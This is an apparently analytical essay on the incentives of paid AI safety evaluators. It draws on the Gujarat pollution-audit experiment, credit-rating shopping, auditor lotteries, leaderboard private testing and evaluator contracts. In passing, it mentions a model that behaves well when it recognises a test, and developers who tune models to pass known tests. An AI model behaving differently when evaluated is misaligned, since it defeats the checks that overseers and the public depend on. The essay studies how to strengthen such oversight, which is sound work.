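Weil would replace private regulators with insurers. If developers had to carry liability insurance, an insurer that misjudged a developer would pay the resulting claims, and no official would have to discover that it had been careless. Weil points to Underwriters Laboratories, an American product-testing organisation that fire insurers backed in 1894 because they were paying for electrical fires. Brundage and colleagues also call insurers natural clients for auditors, though they list industry levies and payments from business customers as alternatives. But in a catastrophe big enough to bankrupt it, an insurer has little more at stake than an ordinary auditor. Weil would therefore keep public oversight for such risks and make insurers disclose their risk assessments.

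Another scheme has auditors check each other. *Sealing the Audit-Runtime Gap for LLM Skills* (2026) proposes it for "skills", the add-ons that give AI agents new abilities. Auditors put down a deposit and lose some of it if they vote against the majority. In a simulation with 15 honest auditors and five malicious ones, honest auditors' holdings grew from 100 tokens to 189 over 600 rounds, while the malicious auditors lost almost everything. Auditors who were right only 80% of the time still ended with 148. But the scheme assumes an honest majority. If most auditors skipped the work and voted that a skill was safe, an auditor who reported a real problem would lose part of their deposit.

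Journalists and other commentators might supply some of the missing scrutiny. *Media and responsible AI governance* (2025) models them as a fourth group that can choose to investigate, alongside developers, regulators and users. It builds on an earlier finding that safe development depends on users trusting developers only when regulators are effective. Users therefore need someone to tell them whether regulators are effective.

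Supporters of bounties don't seem to have answered Bova and colleagues directly, but some have a different kind of bounty in mind. Under *fine-insured bounties*, anyone who exposes a violation is paid from the violator's fine, and potential violators must insure against being fined. Extinction Bounties' *Compare and Contrast* says the main advantage is that anyone, not just the state, can catch a violation. *Fine insured bounties as AI deterrent* adds that even a vague suspicion is worth money, because an insurer could charge more to someone with a history of buying AI chips.

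This avoids part of the problem. A developer can't adjust its behaviour to the quality of its regulator if it doesn't know who is watching, and an employee who already knows about a violation has no testing cost to recover. Bounty hunters would still lose interest as violations became rare, though more slowly if looking for them was cheap. The same advocates accept in Extinction Bounties' *The Catches* that collusion, false accusations and a chilling effect on innovation are serious problems. Bova and colleagues warn that auditors paid by bounty might exaggerate what they find. They add that a reputation system that rated auditors by the number of developers they caught would amount to a bounty, even without payment.

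Software companies already pay *bug bounties* to people who report security flaws, apparently with good results. These differ from the bounties in the model because the company offers them itself and usually isn't punished when someone finds a flaw. Bova and colleagues think bug bounties would have the same problem if a regulator penalised companies for the results. Rethink Priorities' *AI Safety Bounties* predicts that bounties will work less well for AI safety than for cybersecurity anyway, because problems in AI systems are harder to fix quickly.

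Open bounties seem best suited to violations that an insider or a neighbour could notice, such as a secret training run, because outsiders have no access to an unreleased model.

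## The Gujarat experiment: auditors assigned at random and paid from a common pool

So far, only models have supported the idea that someone other than the client should choose and pay the evaluator. Economists and the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat tested it on real auditors in a two-year experiment covering 473 industrial plants, most of them textile factories (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013, *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*).

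### An audit that cost less than its measurements

Since 1996, Gujarat has required plants likely to pollute heavily to get a private audit every year. Under the original system, each plant chose and paid its own audit firm. The firm was supposed to visit three times a year, measure the pollutants in the plant's wastewater and chimney gases, and send a report to the regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. A firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could decertify auditors for false reports.

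In practice, plants could shop around for a lenient auditor. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average (roughly $480), but a proper audit of a textile plant cost around 40,000. Auditors and plants told the researchers that 10,000 to 15,000 rupees could buy a report. At those prices, many auditors can't have been taking all the measurements.

The regulator thought the reports were unreliable and barely looked at them. Manufacturers went to court to end the audits. They complained that the regulator had never done anything with the reports, according to a Harvard Kennedy School (2016) teaching case. In 2010 the court kept the audits and ordered the regulator to use them.

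### The four changes

The researchers randomly put 233 of the plants under new rules for 2009 and 2010, and left the other 240 under the old system as a control group. The new rules had four parts:

1. *Random assignment.* The researchers drew each plant's auditor at random, and the plant had to accept the result.
2. *Pooled pay.* Auditors received a flat 45,000 rupees per plant from a central fund, enough to cover the measurements and leave a small profit.
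3. *Back-checks.* Staff from engineering colleges turned up unannounced and repeated a random 20% of the readings, typically about ten days after the auditor's visit. Auditors knew the odds but not the dates.
4. *Accuracy pay.* In the second year only, the most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000. The average stayed at 45,000.

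The bonus depended on the gap between an auditor's readings and the back-checks, averaged over several water and air pollutants. Near the end of the second year, the colleges also back-checked some control plants without warning the auditors, which let the researchers measure how honestly auditors reported under the old system.

### Readings just below the limit

The clearest evidence of cheating came from readings of particles in boiler smoke, for which the legal limit is 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Auditors in the control group reported that 93% of plants were within the limit, with 73% of plants between 75% and 100% of it. The back-checks found only 19% of plants in that range and 59% over the limit.

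Economists call this pile-up *bunching*. It doesn't prove cheating by itself, because plants might clean up just enough to comply, or the regulator might have set the limit at a level most plants could barely meet. But in either case, the back-checks would have shown bunching too.

The back-checks also found more very clean plants than the auditors did. An auditor has no obvious reason to make a clean client look dirtier, so some auditors were probably writing down a plausible number without measuring anything, as the model of a paid evaluator predicts.

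For all pollutants together, the results were:

| | Old system | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Readings within the limit, according to auditors | 85% | 67% |
| Readings within the limit, according to back-checks | 56% | 62% |
| Readings falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | 5% |
| Share of reported passes that were really over the limit | 34% | 8% |

(The last two rows are net figures, so they leave out any errors that cancelled out.)

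The new rules cut false reports of compliance by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. They also made a pass much more informative. Under the old system, a pass lowered the chance that a reading was really over the limit from 44% to 34%, compared with a drop from 38% to 8% under the new rules. But some cheating continued. For particles, auditors under the new rules reported 39% of their readings just below the limit, compared with 14% in the back-checks.

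### The same auditors in both groups

The new rules must have changed how auditors behaved, whether or not they also attracted more honest auditors. Some audit firms worked in both groups at once (9 of 42 firms in the first year and 15 of 34 in the second), so the researchers could compare the same firm's reports under both sets of rules. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading within the limit at a plant under the new rules than at a control plant. The difference for all auditors was 15 points.

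This comparison also makes it unlikely that auditors improved just because they had more money, since a richer firm could have done better work at its control plants too. The evidence is weaker when Duflo and colleagues compare each firm's readings directly with the back-checks. The estimated improvement is still sizeable, but with fewer readings, it isn't statistically significant.

### Which plants polluted less

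About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at both groups of plants and found that it was 0.21 standard deviations lower on average under the new rules. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, from J-PAL, the research network the economists belong to, puts the fall at 28%. Most of the fall was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from zero. A few extremely dirty control plants increase the estimate, and capping the top 1% of readings reduces it from 0.21 to 0.11 standard deviations.

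The share of readings within the limit hardly changed, because the dirtiest plants made nearly all the reductions and many of them remained over the limit. Those plants cut the most because they were the most likely to face severe penalties. The regulator threatened to close a plant or cut off its power in more than 70% of cases when it was more than ten times over the limit, but in fewer than 10% when it was less than 1.5 times over. Honest audits therefore changed the behaviour of plants that had a lot to lose, which is consistent with the condition for deterring developers.

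A parallel experiment increased the regulator's own inspections from about two a year to four. *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), a report to a funder, gives a preliminary estimate that this cut pollution by 0.1 standard deviations, which wasn't statistically significant. The researchers suspect that the extra inspections had little effect because an inspection was still several steps away from a penalty. But the estimates are too imprecise to show that better audits worked better than more inspections.

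### The four parts in terms of B, q and L

Random assignment and pooled pay lower B, the value of keeping the client happy. Plants under the new rules could no longer drop an auditor for an unfavorable report, and auditors could no longer win business from them by being known as lenient. B may not have reached zero, since a plant could still offer a bribe.

Back-checks raise q, the probability that a false report comes to light. They can also expose an auditor who did no work at a clean plant, because a made-up pollution reading will often differ from the true one even there. In the AI example, by contrast, a skipped test can come to light only if the model is unsafe.

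This makes honesty much easier to enforce. The table shows how large L must be to make the AI evaluator test and report honestly, with the usual numbers and an overseer that excuses honest misses:

| What can come to light, with probability 0.2 | Client value B = 2 | Client value B = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Only a false clean report on an unsafe model | 18.5 | 12.5 |
| Any skipped test or hidden failure | 10 | 2.5 |

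In the bottom right corner, skipping a test saves the evaluator c = 0.5 and costs it qL, where q = 0.2, so an L of 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 is enough to deter skipping. If the evaluator still depends on the developer, L must be at least 10, as before, to stop it from hiding failures.

Duflo and colleagues estimate that taking real measurements cost an auditor about 26,000 rupees more per plant than making them up, but the new fee was only 21,000 rupees higher than the old average price. The fee was also flat, so it gave auditors a reason to do the work only if cheating could cost them future payments.

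The accuracy bonus adds directly to L. An auditor in the least accurate quarter earned 17,500 rupees less per audit than one in the most accurate half, but an auditor could save 26,000 by not measuring. If auditors cared only about the payments written into the rules, many of them should have kept making up the numbers. Yet auditors under the new rules reported higher pollution from the start, though the rules specified no penalty for inaccuracy in the first year.

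The auditors may have expected the regulator to decertify cheats, or at least to stop giving them work. They may also have disliked lying once it was no longer normal. The model correctly predicts the direction of the effect, but if it counted only the written payments, it would predict more cheating than the researchers found.

The experiment didn't test the model's more pessimistic prediction, that evaluators lose interest once their clients behave well. Around 40% of readings were still over the limit at the end, so auditors always had violations to find.

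### What a single package can't show

Every plant under the new rules got all the changes at once, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. Duflo and colleagues had too few plants to test the changes separately, and they doubt that some would work alone. Without back-checks, auditors could keep the higher fee or share it with the plant. Without random assignment, lenient auditors would attract more business, and back-checks would have to outweigh that incentive.

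There is some weaker evidence about individual parts of the package. When the accuracy bonus began, reported pollution in the treatment group rose by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the control group. Auditors also reported more accurately at control plants after a recent surprise back-check there. Neither finding comes from a randomized test of that part alone, and the bonus began at the same time as a new draw of auditors.

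Plants could also skip the audit report, and about 30% of them in each group did so in a typical year, despite the threat of closure. Duflo and colleagues see signs that these included especially dirty plants in the control group. They also warn that the effects might fade after two years, for example if the back-checkers began to collude with the auditors.

### What Gujarat kept

According to J-PAL's *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution*, the regulator's new guidelines required that auditors be randomly assigned and their work double-checked. Since 2015, software has assigned the auditors, so neither auditors nor officials can choose who audits which plant, and plants pay a fixed fee.

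The regulator didn't go on to adopt the on-site back-checks. *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019), by 3ie, which helped fund the research, found that officials were still only reading the audit reports. One former official said the regulator had adopted the practicable suggestions and left the rest for later. 3ie suggests that a shortage of staff or money, or the influence of existing auditors, might explain the delay. The regulator was still assigning auditors at random in 2020, according to Simpliance's *Gujarat Pollution Control Board (GPCB) Issues Office Orders* (2020). So Gujarat lowered B but did much less to raise q.

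India's national auditor, the Comptroller and Auditor General (CAG), later looked at reports on 26 plants from 2017 to 2019. According to CAG's *Other important issues*, a chapter of its 2022 review of air pollution in Gujarat, only six of these reports calculated the plant's total emissions, and five of those calculations were wrong. Some of the auditors' chimney readings also disagreed with the regulator's own data. These may have been honest mistakes, and many of the plants were much larger than those in the experiment. But regular back-checks would probably have revealed the problems sooner.

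The Indian states of Odisha and Andhra Pradesh considered Gujarat's system but didn't adopt it. India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) has since issued national rules that require random assignment, though another clause still mentions audits assigned by the company behind a project. The rules leave fees to later guidelines. Mongabay India's *external auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025) points out that they also don't mention the conflict of interest that payment can create. It is probably too early to judge the audits, since the environment minister was still promoting them in June 2026 as a new way to curb illegal mining (*Third-Party Audits Mandated to Curb Illegal Mining*, 2026).

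### Assigned auditors in Italy and South Korea

In 2011 Italy passed a law requiring auditors of municipal accounts to be chosen by lottery instead of by local politicians. Each municipality switched when its current auditor's term ended, so researchers could compare those that switched early with those that switched late. The share of auditors reappointed for a second term fell from 57% before the reform to about 1% after it.

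*From Lapdogs to Watchdogs* (Vannutelli, 2022) finds that the lottery raised debt repayments by 9% and budget surpluses by 8%, mainly because municipalities collected more property tax. The effects were stronger where the previous auditor lived locally, or was in a first term and could still get a second, as one would expect if B had been distorting the audits.

Barone, Conti and colleagues (2020), in *Auditors' Conflict of Interest*, studied the same reform and found that reported surpluses fell and municipalities showed more official signs of financial distress. They think the new auditors were revealing problems that the old ones had hidden. To check this, they used Benford's law, which predicts how often genuine figures begin with each digit. They found that signs of manipulation did not change in Italy as a whole but fell in the centre and south.

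Vannutelli's comparison seems more reliable, partly because it excludes regions that set their own fiscal rules, some of which Barone and colleagues use as controls. But a supporter of the lottery could claim success either way, because better accounts could be a sign of discipline and worse ones a sign of more honest reporting. In Gujarat the researchers had their own pollution readings, so they could tell whether a plant was cleaner or its auditor was more lenient.

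The results from South Korea are also mixed. Under a system introduced in 2019, companies choose their financial auditor for six years, then the regulator chooses one for the next three. Kim and Kim associate the system with better financial reporting. But Asia Business Daily's *Accounting Association Also Raises Need to Ease Designated Audit* describes an analysis in which quality improved mainly in the year *before* the regulator's auditor arrived. The analysis found no evidence of better audits at companies that received a designated auditor for breaching financial criteria.

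The early improvement makes sense if companies and their auditors tidy up the accounts before a new auditor sees them. In that case, having the regulator choose the auditor may work more because the old auditor worries about being checked than because the new one is independent.

### How much carries over to AI

Pollution has a standard method of measurement, so a second team could visit the same chimney a few days later and repeat the reading. But two teams that test the same AI model may get different results because they use different *harnesses* (the software, tools and budget for running it), so a disagreement wouldn't show that either had cheated.

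A back-checker could instead repeat part of the first evaluator's test on a saved copy of the model, using the same harness. This would show whether the evaluator did the work it described, but not whether the test was any good. The evaluator would need to hand over scores and transcripts, because when a model is safe, a made-up verdict of "clean" looks the same as an honest one.

The plants in Gujarat knew when the auditor was coming, so they could run their pollution controls just for that day, much as a model may behave well when it recognises a test. Unannounced back-checks help with this at a factory but may not work on a model that recognises a test by its contents.

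The regulator also had dozens of audit firms to draw from, and any of them could measure a boiler's smoke. An AI overseer looking for specialists in biological weapons might find only two or three suitable evaluators, and a developer could try to stay on good terms with all of them. If those evaluators also relied on the developer for model access or computing credits in their other work, assigning them at random and paying them from a pool wouldn't reduce B to zero.

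Random assignment can also waste expertise. Vannutelli finds that its benefits in Italy were larger when the assigned auditor had more expertise. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year where they need time to learn about a client, although longer assignments increase the risk of collusion. Evaluators embedded in AI companies would need that time.

Finally, Gujarat's regulator was willing to punish plants, and had cut off the utilities of about one in ten in the year before the experiment. Even so, only the plants that faced the harshest penalties cut their pollution. An overseer without comparable powers might get more honest reports about AI models but not safer models.

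Proposals to pay AI evaluators from a common fund therefore copy only part of the Gujarat reforms. In the worked example, pooled pay and random assignment lower the L needed for honesty from 18.5 to 12.5 at best, while back-checks that can expose any skipped test lower it to 10, even if the developer is still the client. An AI overseer that could adopt only one of these reforms should probably choose back-checks, which were also the hardest part to maintain in Gujarat.

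## Credit ratings: hiring several assessors and publishing the best result

A developer can hire three honest evaluators and publish only the most favourable report. Back-checks can catch an evaluator that skipped the test or hid a failure, but they do little about this practice, because the evaluator behind the published report did nothing wrong. In finance the practice is called *ratings shopping*, and economists have studied it closely because it may have contributed to the financial crisis of 2007–2009.

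### A market where the seller chooses the rating

A credit rating grades how likely a borrower is to repay a bond, with AAA as the top grade. Investors rely on the rating, but the *issuer* (the company or bank selling the bond) usually pays for it. The rating agency Moody's began charging issuers in 1970, and its rival Standard & Poor's (S&P) followed in 1974.

Before 2008, an issuer could ask an agency for a rating, see it and then decide whether to buy it. If the issuer said no, the agency earned little or nothing, and investors never saw the rating. *The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2010) quotes Brian Clarkson, then president of Moody's, admitting that investors didn't know which agencies had looked at a deal but hadn't ended up rating it. The agencies also depended on a few large clients. In one official sample of deals backed by risky mortgages, 12 banks brought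 in 80% of the business.

### When an agency inflates a rating

In the model by Bolton and colleagues, a bond is equally likely to be good or bad. A good bond never defaults, and a bad one defaults with probability p. The agency posts a fee f, then analyses the bond and classifies it correctly with probability e. It proposes a rating, and the issuer decides whether to buy it. Issuers never buy a bad rating, since it would only deter investors.

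Suppose the analysis suggests that a bond is bad. If the agency calls it good anyway, it collects the fee. But if the bond then defaults, investors discover the lie and ignore the agency from then on, which costs it future profits worth R. A bond that looks bad defaults with probability e × p, so the agency inflates the rating if

f > e·p·R

If the fee is 2, bad bonds default 40% of the time and the analysis is right 90% of the time, a rating agency needs at least 5.6 at stake to stay honest. If an economic boom cuts the default rate of bad bonds to 10%, that minimum rises to 22. An AI evaluator that has found a failure faces the same choice, with the fee replacing B, e × p replacing q, and R replacing L.

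The fee depends on who reads the rating. Sophisticated investors understand the agency's incentives and learn nothing from a rating it would give to any bond. Trusting investors take every rating at face value. An issuer will therefore pay at most what an inflated rating lets it earn by selling more to trusting investors, minus what it could earn by selling to everyone without a rating. When more investors are trusting, the agency can charge a higher fee and is more tempted to inflate. Bolton and colleagues expect ratings to be worst in booms, when investors check less and defaults are rare.

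### Why two agencies can be worse than one

A second rating would help investors if they always saw both, but an issuer can publish only the better one. Suppose half of all bonds are bad, and two honest agencies are each right 90% of the time, with independent errors. A single agency calls a bad bond good 10% of the time, but an issuer that consults both can get at least one good rating for a bad bond 19% of the time. When the agencies disagree, the bond is as likely to be bad as good, but a trusting investor who sees only the good rating thinks there is a 90% chance that it is good.

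Bolton and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, one honest agency serves the market better than two if issuers can shop for ratings. Trusting investors buy too much, and the high prices they pay can drive sophisticated investors away. Two honest agencies do better than one that inflates ratings, so competition would help if it made agencies honest. But in a two-period version of the model, which derives the agencies' future profits instead of assuming them, competition doesn't affect whether they are honest. The best arrangement is to have two agencies and make issuers buy a rating from both.

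In the model in Skreta and Veldkamp's *Ratings Shopping and Asset Complexity*, ratings are inflated even though agencies are always honest. Issuers had been paying for ratings since the 1970s, but Skreta and Veldkamp argue that inflation became obvious only in the 2000s because bonds had become more complicated. Agencies give a simple bond nearly the same rating, so an issuer has little to gain by shopping, but their ratings of a complex bond can differ a lot, and the highest one is likely to be too high.

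For example, suppose agencies score bonds out of 100, with errors that follow a bell curve. If the errors have a standard deviation of 1 point, the higher of two honest scores is too high by about 0.6 points on average. With a standard deviation of 10 points, the average error is about 5.6 points for the higher of two scores and 8.5 for the highest of three. AI models are probably closer to the complex bonds, since two competent teams can get quite different results from the same model.

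### Three honest evaluators and one published report

With the usual numbers, an honest evaluator detects an unsafe model with probability 0.6 and never raises a false alarm. Suppose a developer hires several evaluators, whose tests miss dangers independently of one another, and publishes a clean report if it gets one.

| Evaluators hired | Chance that an unsafe model gets at least one clean report | Unsafe share if the developer publishes only a clean report | Unsafe share if every report is public and clean |
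|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 9.1% | 9.1% |
| 2 | 64% | 13.8% | 3.8% |
| 3 | 78% | 16.4% | 1.6% |
| 5 | 92% | 18.7% | 0.3% |

The last two columns describe the same tests. Three clean reports out of three are very reassuring, but an overseer who sees one clean report out of an unknown number knows little more than before any testing, when the unsafe share was 20%. No evaluator has lied, so raising the evaluator's loss L wouldn't help.

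Shopping for a clean report is also cheap. A developer with an unsafe model that hires evaluators one at a time needs 2.5 of them on average to get one. If each charges 0.5, enough to cover the test, the developer pays 1.25 on average, compared with the 10 it would lose if a test exposed the model publicly.

This weakens deterrence too. If the developer faces no penalty for unpublished failures, the effective detection rate is 36% with two evaluators and 22% with three. Deterring a developer that gains 3 by cutting its safety work requires a detection rate of at least 30%. So with three evaluators to choose from, such a developer would cut its safety work even if the overseer required a published report on every model.

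Evaluators that use similar methods tend to miss the same dangers. If they all missed the same ones, an unsafe model would get a clean report 40% of the time however many evaluators the developer hired, but extra reports would add no information even if they were all public. A developer may also shop for a clean report in good faith. Tests do raise false alarms, and a company that believes its model is safe will easily persuade itself that the evaluator who failed it made a mistake.

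### What the agencies did before 2008

The worst ratings before the crisis were for *collateralized debt obligations* (CDOs). To create a CDO, a bank pools loans or bonds and sells slices of the pool. Investors in the AAA slice get paid first, so the bank wants that slice to be as large as possible.

Griffin and Tang (2009), in *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, obtained one major agency's data on 916 CDOs issued from 1997 to 2007. They compared the size of each AAA slice with the size the agency's own model implied. The actual slice was larger in 84% of cases, and on average it was larger by 12.1% of the whole deal. The differences were largest for the deals where the model implied the smallest AAA slices. In the bottom fifth, the model implied an AAA rating for 43% of the deal, but the agency gave it to 69%.

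The quality of the CDO's manager and protections such as insurance, which might justify overruling the model, didn't explain the agency's adjustments. CDOs with larger adjustments later had more downgrades. Griffin and Tang estimate that the AAA slices would have been rated BBB on average, three letter grades lower, if the agency had followed its model and its own default standards.

These adjustments look like *catering*, in which the agency changes its rating to win business. In pure shopping, the agencies rate honestly and the issuer selects among their ratings. Griffin, Nickerson and Tang (2013), in *Rating Shopping or Catering?*, tried to separate the two using 2,790 CDOs. They found that AAA slices rated by both Moody's and S&P defaulted more often than slices rated by only one of them, even though investors had paid extra for the slices with two ratings. If issuers were only shopping,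 the slices with two ratings should have done better, because a single rating might be the only good one the issuer could get.

For 716 of the deals, Griffin and colleagues also had both agencies' assumptions. Their estimates of default probability differed by 30% on average, yet the two agencies nearly always gave the same AAA rating. When Moody's assumptions allowed a 10% larger AAA slice than S&P's did, S&P typically adjusted its result upwards by 7%. Moody's adjusted its own upwards by 3.5% when S&P was more lenient. These adjustments also predicted later downgrades.

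Catering still depends on shopping, since an agency has to please the issuer only if the issuer can go elsewhere. The calculation for honest AI evaluators may therefore understate the problem, because a developer that can choose among several reports also gives each evaluator a stronger reason to conceal a failure.

### Whether it matters who pays

Moody's was already charging issuers for ratings when S&P began doing so in 1974, so researchers could use Moody's as a comparison. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) compares the two agencies' ratings of the same corporate bonds from 1971 to 1978. Moody's ratings were higher than S&P's before the switch, but the difference disappeared afterwards. S&P's ratings rose by about a fifth of a rating category on average, and only for bonds whose issuers were likely to pay higher fees or had more to gain from a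 better rating.

Higher ratings can also be more accurate. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) finds that after agencies started charging issuers, they became better at predicting defaults relative to investor-paid agencies. An issuer may give an agency more information than an investor could, just as a developer can give its chosen evaluator better access.

More recent comparisons favour investor-paid agencies. *Estimating the Costs of Issuer-Paid Credit Ratings* (Cornaggia and Cornaggia, 2013) compared Moody's with Rapid Ratings, which charges subscribers. Moody's was slower to spot companies in trouble and worse at ranking companies by risk. It was still slower after allowing for its efforts to keep ratings stable.

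Investor-paid ratings can also be biased by the positions clients hold, according to research described in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018). An insurer that had already covered an AI developer might similarly prefer not to hear that the model was unsafe. Skreta and Veldkamp also warn that if investors commissioned the ratings, the shopping bias would disappear but the market for information could collapse.

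Having issuers pay for ratings seems to have slightly raised the ratings of ordinary corporate bonds, while CDO ratings were greatly inflated. This fits the theory that complexity makes it worthwhile for issuers to shop for ratings, but agencies can also hide catering to issuers more easily when a rating is complex.

### After the crisis

In 2008 New York's attorney general, Andrew Cuomo, got the three largest agencies to agree to charge issuers for initial analysis whatever the rating. The agreement covered only structured products such as CDOs, reportedly for three years. US regulators also banned agencies from selling consulting services related to their ratings, and the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 called for issuers to disclose which agencies they had approached. Moody's and S&P later reached large settlements with the US government over their pre-crisis ratings and promised to protect the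 quality of their ratings.

Herpfer and Maturana (2025), in *Who Prices Credit Rating Inflation?*, tested whether the agencies changed. They studied company loans whose interest rate rises automatically when the borrower's rating falls. Under a 2005 loan to Disney, for example, a fall from A to A- could have cost the company up to $225,000 a year. An agency that cares about its client's costs will hesitate more over downgrades that cost the client more.

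They did find that the agency was 26% less likely to downgrade when the cost of a downgrade was one standard deviation higher. The pattern held within a single loan over time, so it doesn't just reflect which companies choose such loans. It was stable from 2001 to 2016, and the settlements didn't weaken it. The banks that made the loans charged extra for the risk of an inflated rating, but the investors who later bought the loans mostly didn't, much like the trusting investors in the model.

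This evidence covers only one part of the market and tests catering more than shopping. Other reforms may have helped. *An Empirical Analysis of Changes in the Relative Timeliness* (Berwart, Guidolin and Milidonis) finds that investor-paid agencies' lead in spotting changes shrank after US reforms between 2002 and 2006. But fines and promises don't seem to have been enough while the client still chose and paid the agency.

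### Private tests on an AI leaderboard

The closest evidence from AI comes from rankings of model quality. Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, shows users answers from two anonymous models and asks which answer is better. It turns the votes into a score for each model, and a high score is valuable publicity.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that some companies privately tested many versions of a model and could then publish only the best one. Meta tested at least 27 in the lead-up to releasing Llama 4. The paper's conference version adds that one developer tested 27 variants and published a single model, which took second place.

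To see how much luck could affect a model's score, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1069 and 1052, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1097 and 1059. The researchers also simulated the gain from testing many variants, but they report it as about 100 points for ten variants in one place and about 50 points for twenty in another. They acknowledge that several of them worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.

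In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena's operators pointed out that the two identical copies had overlapping margins of error, and that the size of the simulated gain depended on a variance the researchers had picked arbitrarily. They estimated that testing 50 variants with 3,000 votes adds about 11 points, and that the gain disappears as new votes come in. They also said that any company could test privately, and that helping developers find their best model was good.

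New votes remove the effect of luck, as the operators say, but not the advantage of having picked the version that best suits Arena's voters, which may not be the best version for anything else. Safety evaluators also can't count on a steady supply of new data, because a thorough test is expensive and may happen only once.

Testing several versions for safety and releasing one that passes can be sensible. If each version has an independent 20% chance of being unsafe, 9.1% of the released versions will be unsafe, the same as with a single version and a single test. But versions of one model often share flaws. If five versions are all unsafe for the same reason and each test has an independent chance of missing the flaw, there is a 92% chance that at least one version will pass.

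Singh and colleagues recommended publishing every score permanently and capping the number of private variants, perhaps at three at a time. Under Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, its policy as of April 2026, developers can still test several unreleased versions, receive the results privately and withdraw a version before testing is complete. If they release one of these versions, Arena marks its score as preliminary until enough new votes come in. Once Arena starts testing a public model, nobody can stop the test or hold back the score. These rules address lucky scores but still let developers use private results to choose which version to release.

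### Payment in advance, publication and registration

Paying an agency before it reports stops it from inflating a rating to earn the fee. But in the model by Bolton and colleagues, it doesn't stop the issuer from hiding a bad rating, and an agency that has already been paid has no reason to work carefully. If nobody can check its work, the agency does none, issuers realise this and stop hiring it, and the market breaks down. Bolton and colleagues therefore want someone to oversee the agencies' methods as well. Upfront payment would change little for AI evaluators, since fees that don't depend on the result are already common.

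Compulsory publication directly targets ratings shopping. In the model, combining it with payment in advance produces the best possible result, provided that agencies still do careful work. *Information Acquisition and Rating Agencies* similarly finds that having issuers pay is efficient if disclosure can be forced, but distorts information otherwise.

Issuers buy fewer ratings when they can't hide the bad ones. An AI developer that had to disclose every result might likewise hire only one evaluator, or none. The overseer would need to set a minimum number of evaluations, much as Bolton and colleagues would require two ratings. If some findings are too dangerous to publish in full, the developer could publish the verdict and give the details only to the overseer.

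The public and the overseer can't enforce publication of a report they don't know exists. Registering each evaluation before it starts, as medical researchers do with clinical trials, would solve this. The entry would name the evaluator, the exact version of the model, the risk and the method, and the evaluator would later add the result or explain why there wasn't one.

Registering evaluations does some good even if developers don't have to publish the results. Griffin and colleagues note that pure shopping is harmless if investors know how many ratings the issuer asked for. If a register shows three evaluations and the developer publishes one clean report, a careful reader will assume the other two went badly. Readers who take the clean report at face value still need all the results to be public.

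A developer has a reason to leave an evaluation off the register, so evaluators should probably have to register it too. An evaluator that depends on a licence would risk losing it by accepting an unregistered job. This rule would have to override any contract that lets the developer decide what the evaluator publishes.

Registration wouldn't cover what happens before anyone commissions an evaluation. Bolton and colleagues expect issuers and agencies to keep talking informally under any rule. Griffin and Tang report that banks had free access to the agencies' rating software, so they often knew the likely result before asking for a rating. Similarly, a developer with a copy of an evaluator's test can run it in private, adjust its model until it passes, and only then register an evaluation. Evaluators can make this harder by keeping some tests secret.

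## The contracts, laws and pledges that govern paid AI evaluators in 2026

An AI developer usually picks its own evaluator and can often decide how much of the evaluator's findings others may read. Lawmakers and developers announced many new arrangements for outside testing in 2026, most of which create more work for evaluators but leave both powers with the developer.

### What a fixed fee leaves out

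OpenAI offers its outside evaluators direct payment or free credits for its models, and neither depends on what they find. The client value B can still be large, because the evaluator hopes for more work.

Suppose an evaluator earns $0.4 million a year in profit from one developer and expects that to continue indefinitely. At a discount rate of 10%, the future profit is worth $4 million today. If reporting a failure creates a 50% chance of losing the client, the report costs the evaluator $2 million on average. This loss, which comes entirely from fixed fees, is the B of 2 in the worked examples.

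A longer contract would reduce B. If the developer couldn't cancel for five years, the evaluator would risk only the profit after those five years, and B would fall to about 1.2. The potential loss L needed to make the evaluator report a failure it had found would then fall from 10 to 6.2. But B would rise back to 2 as the contract neared its end.

### The power to approve publication

The contract excerpts that OpenAI released also require evaluators to get the company's written approval before publishing anything from their work. OpenAI says this review checks for confidentiality and factual accuracy, but the clause doesn't limit the review to those grounds. Confidential information includes unreleased models, their outputs, any work that an evaluator creates by using them, and the terms of the contract itself.

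OpenAI has approved reports by METR, Apollo Research and the security company Irregular, so the clause doesn't stop all publication. But outsiders can't tell how many reports it has delayed, softened or prevented.

These rules probably reduce q, the chance that a false clean report is discovered. The easiest way to catch an evaluator that skipped a test is to read its transcripts, which outsiders can see only with the developer's permission. The restriction loosens once a model is public, but if a worrying result leads the developer to shelve the model, the evaluator may have to stay silent for longer.

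One of the excerpted contracts ends confidentiality after two years, except for trade secrets, and allows any disclosure that a law or court requires. A legislature could therefore give an overseer access to test records even where contracts like this one apply.

None of the excerpts sets a penalty for a false clean report. A developer has little reason to ask for such a penalty, because a false clean report is unlikely to harm the developer. L is therefore mostly the evaluator's reputation with people outside the contract.

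### Charities and consulting firms

METR takes no money from AI companies, but it depends on them for access to unreleased models. Kalkar and colleagues point out that the developer controls the terms whether it pays for an evaluation or just agrees to one.

METR's donors may matter more for L than for B. They presumably donate because they want honest reports about AI, and many would stop if METR hid a failure. A commercial evaluator's customers are the developers it evaluates, who are less likely to punish it for being too lenient.

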